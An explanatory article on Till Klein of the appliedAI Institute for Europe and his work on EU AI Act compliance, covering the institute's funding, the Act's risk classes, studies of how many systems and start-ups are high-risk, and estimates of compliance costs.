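# Till Klein on AI Act compliance for companies

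## Who is Till Klein, and what does the AI Act ask of companies?

Till Klein is Head of AI Regulation at the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit company in Munich that publishes studies, training courses and tools on artificial intelligence. He works on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

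Klein's central concern is the work that the Act creates for companies. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's profile of him gives his aim as minimising the time and effort of compliance while promoting the benefits of AI innovation. AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Dr Till Klein*, calls this "making compliance practical". *Input on the AI Omnibus* (Klein, Niemeyer and Deo, 2026), a position paper written with two further colleagues, describes its stance as strengthening both small AI developers and the bodies that govern AI. Klein wants to achieve the Act's goal of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights with less work for companies, not to abolish the Act. His work leaves open how far that work can be reduced before the protection suffers.

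### From quality audits to AI regulation

Klein studied industrial engineering and earned a doctorate in business at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, with a dissertation on how knowledge networks evolve around new technologies. Before working in AI, he spent several years in regulated industries. He was a lead auditor for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management systems (a company's written procedures and responsibilities for keeping its products compliant). He also worked in regulatory affairs for medical devices and was head of quality in Intel's drone division.

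This background matters because the AI Act borrows many of its procedures from the same field. A manufacturer of medical devices has to document its product, run a quality management system and pass a conformity assessment before selling the product, and the Act puts similar demands on the makers of risky AI systems. In appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI Act Kompakt* (2025), a training course for the Munich chamber of commerce, Klein presents the Act as a product safety regulation. As one might expect from someone who has audited such procedures for a living, Klein's publications mostly cover what a company must do, in which order and at what cost, and spend little time on whether Europe should regulate AI at all.

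Klein was first Team Lead and then Head of Trustworthy AI at appliedAI before taking his present title. He also manages the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, a state-funded project that helps smaller companies and public bodies comply with the Act. The OECD's *Till Klein*, a profile from his time as team lead, lists him under academia as a member of the organisation's network of AI experts and of its groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. The institute's profile also links him to the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI.

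### Who owns and pays for the institute

The institute had an average of 35 employees in 2025. Its sole shareholder is a commercial company, appliedAI Initiative GmbH. According to appliedAI, Andreas Liebl founded it in 2017 as part of UnternehmerTUM, a centre for innovation and start-ups near Munich. In 2022 it became a joint venture with IPAI, the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence in Heilbronn. According to the auditors' report on the parent company for that year, REVISA's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2022*, UnternehmerTUM's project company contributed the appliedAI business, valued at 25 million euros, and IPAI's management company paid in 25 million euros in cash. IPAI's main backer is the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, according to the dpa news agency's report *Heilbronn to become a centre for artificial intelligence*.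 Liebl manages the institute and has also been managing director of the parent company.

Donations cover most of the institute's budget. In 2025 it received 5.5 million euros in donations and 1.1 million in programme grants, according to REVISA's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The institute names the KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, a charitable company, as its backer. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists the donor as IPAI Foundation gGmbH. A slide in Klein's 2025 course gives the KI-Stiftung's share of the funding as 100%, which cannot be right for 2025 because grants made up about a sixth of that year's combined donations and grants.

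Bavaria's digital ministry announced a grant of 1.6 million euros for the Accelerator, to run from December 2024 to December 2026 (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales, *KMUs bei der Umsetzung des „AI Act“ der EU unterstützen*, 2025). The minister, Fabian Mehring, called the project a protective shield against sprawling EU regulation. In an interim account a year later, the ministry reported that the project had held more than 40 live training sessions and reached around 4,000 people (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales, *Europaweit einzigartig*, 2026). It added that many participants report reaching compliance faster and more cheaply, but gave no figure for the savings.

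The parent company, appliedAI, sells AI Act compliance services. It offers to identify a customer's high-risk AI uses, make them compliant and train the staff, and it advertises Klein's role at the OECD as part of its expert support. In 2025 it billed the institute about 279,000 euros for services such as personnel, finance, marketing and strategy. The institute ran a commercial operation of its own for the first time that year, with revenue of about 78,000 euros. The institute also lobbies. Klein is one of its six registered lobbyists, the AI Act is the only legislative project in its register entry, and it reported spending between 100,001 and 110,000 euros on lobbying in 2025.

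These interests do not all favour the same conclusions. If many companies face heavy duties, a consultancy has more customers and a ministry has a better case for its support programme. Lighter or later duties, which Klein argues for, would shrink the consultancy's market. The donors' interest is less clear, because the accounts do not link the donations to any particular result. The figures on how many companies fall under the strict rules and how much compliance costs therefore deserve the closest look, since both the parent and the ministry benefit if those figures are high.

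### Provider and deployer

The Act applies directly in every member state and across all industries. It mostly regulates a system's intended use rather than the underlying technology, so the same image-recognition software can be free of duties in one use and subject to strict ones in another. The exception is general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whose developers have duties regardless of how the models are used.

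A company's obligations depend on its role and on the risk class of the system. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private use. The same company can be both a provider and a deployer.

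If a biscuit maker with 300 employees buys a program to screen job applications, the biscuit maker is the deployer, and the software house that built the program and sells it under its own brand is the provider. If the software house built the program on a large AI company's language model, that company is a third party, with the separate duties for general-purpose models. The job applicants have no duties under the Act, which is meant to protect them.

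A company's role can change. If the biscuit maker finds nothing suitable on the market, pays a contractor to write a screening program and introduces it under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations, even though it has never sold software. Klein and his co-authors also note that under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer can take on high-risk obligations unintentionally. For instance, a firm that puts its own brand on a system it bought counts as the provider from then on.

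### The four risk tiers

The biscuit maker could have systems in every tier of the Act. A camera that spots burnt biscuits on the production line, an example from Klein's course, is low-risk. The Act imposes no requirements on such systems and only encourages voluntary good practice, but other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

A chatbot on the firm's website brings transparency obligations under Article 50. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric features, and must label deepfakes.

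The screening program is high-risk, so the Act permits it only under strict requirements. The Act prohibits practices in the top risk category. If the firm installed cameras to judge from workers' faces whether they were happy in their jobs, it would violate the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

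Two of the tiers overlap, so the pyramid diagrams usually used to show them can mislead. A high-risk system that talks to people or generates content must meet the transparency obligations as well. If the biscuit maker's screening program also interviewed applicants by chat, its provider would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is based on Annex I, a list of existing EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk on this basis if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must check the product before sale. The list covered lifts, toys and protective equipment when Klein taught his course in July 2025, and the Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk system. A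 second part of the annex covers sectors such as civil aviation and railways, which Article 2(2) exempts from the ordinary high-risk rules.

The other route runs through Annex III and concerns systems that stand on their own. It covers sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
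- the courts and democratic processes

The biscuit maker's program counts as high-risk in this way because it falls under employment. Both the Commission and Klein use CV sorting as a standard example of a high-risk system.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk class even though their use appears in Annex III. These systems pose no significant risk because they do only a narrow procedural task, improve on work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. In his course, Klein applies this to software that assigns workers, machines and materials on a building site. If the system allocates them by itself, it is high-risk. If it only recommends an allocation, which a person must check and approve, he suggests that it may fall outside the class. The example illustrates his approach, in which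 a company changes the design early to avoid the full set of duties. The approach could go wrong if a site manager approves every recommendation without reading it, because the system would then in effect be making the decisions. The exception fits the biscuit maker's program poorly, because a ranking of applicants shapes the decision about whom to invite.

### Why the weight falls on providers of high-risk systems

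The Act follows the logic of product safety law, in which the manufacturer has to make sure a product complies before it reaches the customer. The software house chose the training data, designed the program and tested it. The biscuit maker sees none of this and could not repair a biased model. So the software house, as the provider, has to meet the technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, write the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment, once for all its customers. The biscuit maker has much less to do, mainly following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the program. Neither has to comply yet, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

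Klein writes so much about start-ups because of this division of labour. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 appliedAI Institute for Europe study funded by the Bavarian ministry through the Accelerator, he and three co-authors observe that most AI start-ups are likely to be providers. Klein and colleagues note in their position paper that most small and medium-sized companies that work with AI are deployers. A start-up with a dozen employees and a hiring product can therefore have far more obligations under the Act than an industrial firm many times its size that uses the product.

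### Main publications, 2022 to 2026

Klein's main publications on the Act either have several authors or list none. He supports the recommendations in the reports he co-signed, though the wording may be someone else's. A paper without named authors represents the institute's position.

- **2022:** Liebl and Klein, *AI Act Impact Survey*, on start-ups in Europe.
- **March 2023:** *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which the institute cites under the name appliedAI, without individual authors.
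- **2025:** Lajla Fetic, Demian Niemeyer and Klein, *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?*, a policy brief on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems with guidance from an authority.
- **March 2026:** Klein, Niemeyer, Akhil Deo, Wolfgang Fischer and Frauke Goll, *Input on the AI Omnibus*.
- **2026:** Philip Hutchinson, Deo, Shahrukh Azhar Ahsan and Klein, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, on the risk classes of 628 German AI start-ups.

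## How many companies face the high-risk duties, and how can they tell?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Klein has co-written two studies that report higher shares. The first, from March 2023, covers 106 AI systems that companies use in departments such as purchasing and marketing. The second, from 2026, covers 628 German AI start-ups, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe argues from it that the Commission's figure is too low for German start-ups. Neither study counts the companies in Europe that have a high-risk system, but together they indicate where such systems occur and how hard they can be to recognise.

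### 106 systems and four questions

The 2023 study names Liebl and Klein as its authors. They took their examples from a public library of AI uses that appliedAI had built in a federally funded project. For each system they asked four questions in order:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines the term?
2. Does it fall within the Act's scope?
3. Does the Act prohibit it?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

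The Act was still under negotiation, so they worked from the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council.

Liebl and Klein found 19 high-risk systems (18%) and 44 low-risk ones (42%). One system, which used face recognition to screen people at an airport, was possibly prohibited. The remaining 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. They expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, but also reported that, based on their talks with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases could end up as low-risk. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk.

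Some of the uncertainty came from the study rather than the law. The descriptions were short, and Liebl and Klein acknowledge that more detail might have settled some cases. Their ratings were also sometimes inconsistent. They rated one bank's money-laundering detector as high-risk because it assesses whether someone has committed a crime, but rated a similar fraud detector as unclear because they doubted that a financial firm acts "on behalf of" the police. The same doubt applies to the money-laundering detector.

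The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) suggests that 40% is not a general measure of how vague the Act is. It combines the 106 systems with 535 that researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern had classified. Almost three in ten of the 641 are high-risk and about one in ten are unclear. Since 42 of the unclear cases come from the original 106, the Kaiserslautern researchers must have classed only around 20 of theirs as unclear. Companies can search the database for systems like their own, but all the labels date from 2023 and reflect neither the final text of the Act nor the exemptions in Article 6(3).

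### Which of the disputed terms are clearer now

Four areas accounted for more than 80% of the unclear cases: law enforcement (13), product safety (12), critical infrastructure (5) and employment (5). The final Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, resolve many of the questions behind these cases. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

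In 2023 it was unclear whether the European or a national definition of critical infrastructure applied. Germany's definition sets thresholds for each type of facility. The final Act refers to the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The European Commission infers from this that a system is high-risk on this ground only if its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The rule is clear, but a software firm may not know which of its customers have that status. The Commission says the firm can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or the customer can demand compliance in its purchasing terms without giving the reason.

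Tools that serve only cybersecurity fall outside this heading. That resolves several of the unclear cases and removes one of the 19 systems that Liebl and Klein had rated as high-risk. The Council had already proposed both rules in November 2022, so neither originated in their study.

The term "safety component" matters for both routes into the high-risk class. Liebl and Klein asked whether the Act's definition or those in sector standards applied, and the European Commission answers that only the Act's definition counts. An AI system in a regulated product is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or limit harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that tunes the combustion in a gas boiler to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though it has no safety purpose. Software that just schedules the heating is not, because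 a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside conformity assessment if they follow harmonised standards, but in the Commission's view this choice does not take the AI system out of the high-risk class.

Predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a part will fail, remains difficult to classify. The Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function where a missed repair could injure someone. But it does not classify a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A back-up can therefore change the classification for critical infrastructure, which partly answers another question from 2023.

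Liebl and Klein wanted the Act to define "task", because Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission instead determines which systems are covered by looking at the information they use. Punctuality, response times and performance ratings count as behaviour or traits, but availability, distance to a delivery address and a forklift permit do not.

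The phrase "on behalf of" covers private firms that do work outsourced by a public authority. On that reading, a bank that screens payments because the law requires it to would probably fall outside the law-enforcement heading. This would resolve some of the cases in the largest unclear group.

The table shows how the draft guidelines apply to five systems that Liebl and Klein could not classify. The last column is an interpretation, not a ruling.

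| System in the 2023 study | Source of the doubt | Probable result under the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suggests recipes | Is a cooking instruction a "task"? | Not high-risk: the users are customers, not workers |
| Delivery schedule for gas cylinders | It sets drivers' routes, using pub owners' orders | Not high-risk: it uses no driver's traits or behaviour |
| Call routing to the best-performing agents | Is routing a call the allocation of a task? | High-risk if it ranks agents by performance |
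| Attack detection in a trading firm's network | Is the firm critical infrastructure? | Not high-risk under that heading: its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Trackside cameras that spot damaged wagons | The cameras are not part of the train | Still open, though the ordinary high-risk rules exempt railways |

### 628 start-ups and five language models

The 2026 study started from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's directory of German AI start-ups. Firms apply to join or are nominated, usually by a venture capital or technology company. The institute reports that it removed 69 of the 687 firms, for example because they had closed, been sold or left Germany. That would leave 618, not the reported 628, so one of these figures must be wrong.

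The researchers had an OpenAI search model read each start-up's public web pages and describe its AI products. This produced 2,451 use cases, with details such as purpose, sector, degree of autonomy and type of data. Five language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral Large and a version of Gemini 2.0) then classified every use case separately, using a prompt in which lawyers and AI experts had turned the Act into instructions. The researchers used the most common answer and resolved ties in favour of the lower risk class. Two human reviewers then checked the labels and discussed any that either rejected. Each start-up received the class of its riskiest use case.

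The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups. One of them sells software that analyses lithium-ion batteries, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product. The other 559 divided as follows:

- 142 were high-risk (25.4%)
- 147 had transparency obligations but were not high-risk (26.3%)
- 270 were low-risk (48.3%)

None of the start-ups had a prohibited system. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 34% if every unclassified start-up were high-risk and 23% if none were.

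High-risk start-ups were most common in health, transport and human resources, with products such as medical devices, self-driving vehicles and hiring software. Of the 111 start-ups that build generative AI, 66 had transparency obligations and only 14 were high-risk, about half the rate of the whole sample. The spread of chatbots and text generators therefore seems to bring more companies under the transparency rules than under the high-risk rules.

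The models' vote matched the reviewers' final decision for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. This figure is better described as agreement than as accuracy, the institute's term, because the reviewers saw the models' label before they decided, which may have swayed them towards it, and nobody classified the start-ups independently for comparison. The models rated 55 start-ups as high-risk that the reviewers considered low-risk (49) or placed under transparency obligations (six). They missed none that the reviewers considered high-risk. Without the human check, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35% instead of 25%.

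The reviewers ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3) because no official guidance on them existed yet. This raises the high-risk share by an unknown amount. The effect may be small for hiring software, since a system that profiles people cannot use the exemptions. There is no effect for regulated products, because the exemptions do not apply to them.

Websites are relevant evidence because, under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional material. Still, the institute concedes that marketing texts can be vague or exaggerated.

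### Does a quarter of start-ups contradict the 5–15% estimate?

The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, while the appliedAI Institute for Europe counted start-ups and gave each one its highest risk class. The institute's conclusion that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups" therefore compares two different measures. A firm with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as one high-risk firm in the institute's figures, but as one high-risk application out of four in a count like the Commission's.

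A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The start-ups had an average of 3.9 use cases each (2,451 divided by 628). Suppose that every use case has the same probability *p* of being high-risk, independently of the others. A start-up then stays out of the high-risk class only if all its use cases do, so the share of high-risk start-ups is

1 − (1 − *p*)^3.9 = 0.254

which gives a *p* of about 0.07. Only 7% of use cases would be high-risk, well within the Commission's range. Under the same assumption, the Commission's 5% to 15% of applications would correspond to between 18% and 47% of start-ups.

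At the other extreme, all of a start-up's use cases share one class. A company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals may sell only medical devices. If every start-up were like this, and high-risk firms had as many use cases as the others, about 25% of use cases would be high-risk and the Commission's estimate would be too low for this group. The true share is probably between 7% and 25%, but we can't tell where from the published figures. The models labelled each use case separately, so the institute could largely settle the question by publishing the percentage of use cases that are high-risk.

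The 2023 study is a fairer comparison because it counted systems. Its 18% is above the Commission's range, but four fewer high-risk systems would have brought it below 15%, and one of the 19 already no longer counts as high-risk under the cybersecurity rule. The share could also rise if some of the unclear cases turn out to be high-risk. Neither sample is representative of all AI applications in Europe.

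The claim that the Commission underestimated the share of high-risk applications is therefore unproven. The institute's figure is still useful to anyone planning advice or supervision for German AI start-ups. They need to know the share of firms affected, because a start-up has to meet the high-risk requirements even if only one of its products is high-risk. A quarter is a reasonable first estimate of that share, though probably somewhat too high because it doesn't account for the exemptions. It is much less useful for ordinary companies, which mostly use AI rather than sell it.

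### A shift planner on both sides of the line

Small differences in design can change a system's risk class. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it relies on neutral information such as expected customer flow. It might easily become high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

Suppose the biscuit maker from the previous section runs a factory shop. Its planning software predicts a rush on Saturday morning, calculates that the shop needs four people and picks them from the staff who have marked themselves as available. None of this involves anyone's behaviour or personality. After an update, the software also ranks staff by punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings, and gives the best-paid shifts to those at the top. The European Commission gives a shift planner very similar to the updated one as an example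 of a high-risk system, and adds that it cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3).

Software that uses only neutral data may still be high-risk. Annex III also covers decisions that affect the terms of employment, which the Commission says include refusing leave and significantly changing regular working hours. If the software permanently moved a part-time worker from mornings to evenings, it could be high-risk even if it used only customer numbers.

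The draft guidelines also weaken Klein's suggestion that his building-site software may fall outside the high-risk class if a person must approve what it recommends. In the Commission's view, a provider cannot take a system out of the class simply by requiring human involvement, because this does not change what the system is for. The human role matters only as evidence that the system does something limited, such as preparatory work or a narrow procedural task. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties would be safer removing personal data from the ranking than adding an approval step.

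### How a company can classify its own systems

Before it can use the four questions, a company needs a list of the AI systems it builds, buys or commissions, including AI features inside ordinary software. Neither study spells out this step. The company can then use the first two questions to remove anything that is not AI or is outside the Act's scope. For each remaining system, it should record who uses it, for what purpose, with which data and whom the results affect, since the risk class usually depends on these details.

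Liebl and Klein advise companies that develop AI to classify it early, because discovering later that a system is high-risk can force an expensive redesign. They recommend involving future users and people with technical, legal and commercial knowledge, and having a lawyer confirm the result before the company makes a large investment. An engineer may know that a shift planner uses punctuality data without realising that this matters for the classification, and a lawyer who knows the rule may be unaware that the system uses such data.

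They also suggest focusing on systems with high strategic value and low risk. This saves work, but it could lead a company to give up a useful high-risk system it could have made safe.

Start-ups should check their advertising too. According to the European Commission, a system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Terms of service that forbid use in hiring do not help if the website promotes the product to recruiters.

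Companies that buy AI should ask the vendor which risk class applies and whether it holds for their intended use, and talk to the vendor before changing that use. If the biscuit maker bought the simple shift planner and then fed it punctuality records to rank its staff, it could turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one and take on the provider's obligations. The appliedAI Institute for Europe recommends that start-ups repeat the classification whenever the product or its use changes.

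In the 2026 study, reviewers thought that more than a quarter of the start-ups that the five models rated as high-risk did not belong in that category. A company that accepted such an automatic rating without checking it could spend money on duties it does not have. The institute's reviewers often lacked details that any provider has about its own product, so a company that knows its system well should be able to settle some of the cases they had to leave open. It can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or the national market surveillance authority about the rest.

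## What do the high-risk duties involve, and what do they cost?

The provider of a high-risk system has to build it to seven technical requirements, run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and monitor the product after selling it. The appliedAI Institute for Europe relies on an estimate that this costs €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product. No provider has had to meet the full set of duties yet, so all cost figures are forecasts.

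Suppose the software company that sells the biscuit maker its hiring program has twelve employees and trained the program on past job applications.

### Seven requirements for the product

The firm needs a risk management process that runs for as long as the program is in use. It has to identify the harm the program could cause in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, then reduce it and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The risks might include the program ranking older applicants too low, or recruiters rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. The firm has to keep a written record of the risks, the steps taken to reduce them, and the tests.

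Data governance requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The firm must document where the data came from, how it was prepared and which biases the firm looked for. Past hiring decisions are difficult to use as training data because they may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. Checking for ethnic bias can require data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows a provider to use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The provider must limit access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

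The technical documentation describes the program's purpose, design, data, tests and limits, and must be ready before the program goes on sale. Small and medium-sized firms may provide it in a simplified form. The appliedAI Institute for Europe calls this a "lower standard of rigour", but it applies only to the paperwork, and the program must still be as safe and accurate as a large company's.

The other four requirements affect how the program works and what its users learn about it:

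- **Logging:** The program records events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened. The firm keeps the logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Instructions for use:** The biscuit maker must learn what the program can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.
- **Human oversight:** Recruiters must be able to understand a ranking, override it and stop the program. The design should also counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
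- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** The program must perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks, such as manipulated training data.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or bias, so the firm has to decide what level is appropriate for a hiring program and be able to justify it to an authority.

### From quality management to monitoring after the sale

The software house also needs a company-wide quality management system, which sets out who is responsible for compliance, how the firm designs and tests its products, how it manages data and what it does when something goes wrong. In a firm of twelve, this could be short procedures with a name next to each task. The original Act allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, to use a simplified version. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this option to all small and medium-sized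 enterprises, so the software house now qualifies.

The firm then carries out a conformity assessment, which it does itself because hiring falls under Annex III. It checks its quality management system against the Act and its technical documentation against the seven requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and registers the program in an EU database. A firm that uses an Article 6(3) exemption skips most of these steps, but must still document its reasoning and make a shorter entry in the database.

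After the sale, the firm must follow a plan for monitoring how the program performs, correct any failure to comply and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission has to publish guidance on this plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for Annex III begin.

Products already on the market get further relief. If the software house lawfully sells its program before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, so it is less useful for software that changes often than for a machine that stays the same for years.

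Member states must also offer small firms training and a contact point for questions, and small firms pay lower fees for outside assessments. The appliedAI Institute for Europe considers it unclear how much money the support measures will save.

### What startups expected in 2022

Liebl and Klein surveyed 113 AI startups and other AI developers in six EU countries in October and November 2022, while the Act was still a draft. They also questioned 15 venture capital firms. About a third of the startups considered their main product high-risk, and including the doubtful cases raises the share to as much as half.

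The startups rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity came next, while logging, human oversight and technical documentation seemed manageable. Many also expected difficulty with the conformity assessment and with staying compliant after the sale. This ranking is plausible because a firm can document what it has built but may be unable to get representative data at a reasonable price.

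National AI associations helped distribute the questionnaire, and companies chose whether to answer, so those worried about the Act may have been more likely to respond. About 65% said they had looked into the Act beforehand, but Liebl and Klein did not test how well anyone understood it.

About half the startups expected the Act to slow their AI development. The other answers are harder to interpret because startups that chose the option labelled "neutral impact" were agreeing with a negative statement, that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits.

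The report also gives two figures, 12% and 16%, for the share of startups that were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The figures probably differ because companies could choose several answers. If 18 startups chose this one, they would account for about 12.7% of the 142 answers given, or 15.9% of the 113 startups. Both figures measure what companies were considering in 2022, not how many left.

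Almost three quarters of the investors expected European AI startups to become less competitive. One said it had moved its first major high-risk AI investment to the United States because of the coming rules. Only 15 firms answered, and just 60% of them had looked into the Act even superficially, so their answers are better read as individual opinions than as a measure of the market.

### The head start of companies that already have a quality system

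Liebl and Klein argue that the duties favour large companies. A manufacturer of regulated products already has a quality management system and staff who have taken products through a conformity assessment, while a startup may have neither. They quoted official cost estimates in their questionnaire of €193,000 to €330,050 for a company without such a system and €159,000 to €202,000 for a company with one. By these estimates, already having a system saves a company about €34,000 at the low end and €128,000 at the high end.

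One example is a two-year-old healthcare startup that was developing software to warn intensive-care staff when the pressure in a patient's brain was about to rise. As a medical device, the software needed certification by a notified body, which the startup expected to cost €300,000 to €400,000. It also expected to wait about 12 months for the assessment to begin, and could not afford the fee for faster treatment. It had no estimate of the AI Act's additional cost and was considering dropping its medical work in favour of AI for music and other creative fields.

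These costs and delays come from medical device law, so they are not evidence of what the AI Act costs. They support the argument about the head start, since an established device maker has already paid for its first certification. But once the startup has its certificate, it has much the same advantage, because the Act lets a company add the AI procedures to an existing quality management system instead of building a second one.

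Experience with regulated products therefore matters more than company size. A large retailer that develops its own hiring software may have no suitable quality system, while a small medical company may have an excellent one. The software house in the example would have to build one from scratch unless its customers had already required something similar.

### Where the cost figures come from

The appliedAI Institute for Europe estimates that setting up and maintaining compliance costs €200,000 to €300,000 per high-risk system in the first year. It rounded this range from the €216,000 to €319,000 in a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission. A second product should cost less, because the company can use the same quality management system for both, but it would still need its own documentation and conformity assessment.

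The 2022 survey adds little independent evidence for the official figures, because the questionnaire showed respondents the two official ranges just before asking for their own estimate. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it. Together, the official ranges run from €159,000 to €330,050. Of the 63 cost estimates, half fell in almost exactly that span, between €160,000 and €330,000, and almost 20% were higher. In their presentation of the results, Liebl and Klein wrote that half the startups "confirm" the assumed cost.

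In a separate study, the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website about the study, puts the cost of applying the Act's technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for small and medium-sized companies. The providers have an interest in lighter rules, and most of the standards did not exist when they gave their views.

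| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official range in the 2022 questionnaire, no quality system | €193,000–330,050 | Setting up the system and assessing one product |
| Official range in the 2022 questionnaire, existing quality system | €159,000–202,000 | Upgrading and maintaining the system and bringing one product to market |
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | €216,000–319,000 | First year, one product, 50 employees |
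| Middle group of startups, 2022 | €160,000–330,000 | The startup's own estimate of all compliance work |
| *Making digital regulation work* | From about €200,000 a year | Applying the standards in a small or medium-sized company |

Two think tanks disagreed in 2021 about what the Commission study implied. In *How much will the Artificial Intelligence Act cost Europe?*, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a smaller company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had all co-written the Commission study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS. They argued that the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, a small part of all AI, and that the highest cost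 estimates describe a company that does none of the required work already, whereas many firms test and document their products anyway.

CEPS has the better case on the total cost for Europe, because costs that arise only for high-risk systems should not be spread over all AI spending. But a startup whose only product is high-risk can't estimate its own extra cost from an average, because that cost depends mostly on how much of the required work it already does.

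### How large is the cost for a startup?

In the 2026 study of German AI startups, the median funding raised was €1.42 million, €1.94 million and €2.42 million in the three risk classes. A cost of €200,000 to €300,000, which could cover a small team's salaries for several months, would be roughly 14% to 21% of the lowest median and 8% to 12% of the highest.

High-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, and the same cost would be only 3% to 4% of that. But a few startups that have raised very large sums pull up the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical startup. The median still counts all the money a company has ever raised, including some it has already spent, and leaves out revenue from customers.

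The appliedAI Institute for Europe also found that funding does not yet reflect the cost of compliance. This is unsurprising because the data dates from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force. The data cannot show how investors will behave once the duties apply, and the institute presents the finding as purely descriptive.

### Harmonised standards and their delay

Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's general wording usable for engineers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC develop them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary (the "presumption of conformity"). A company may choose another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

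In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. According to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 only one standard was in place, and the others were still in development.

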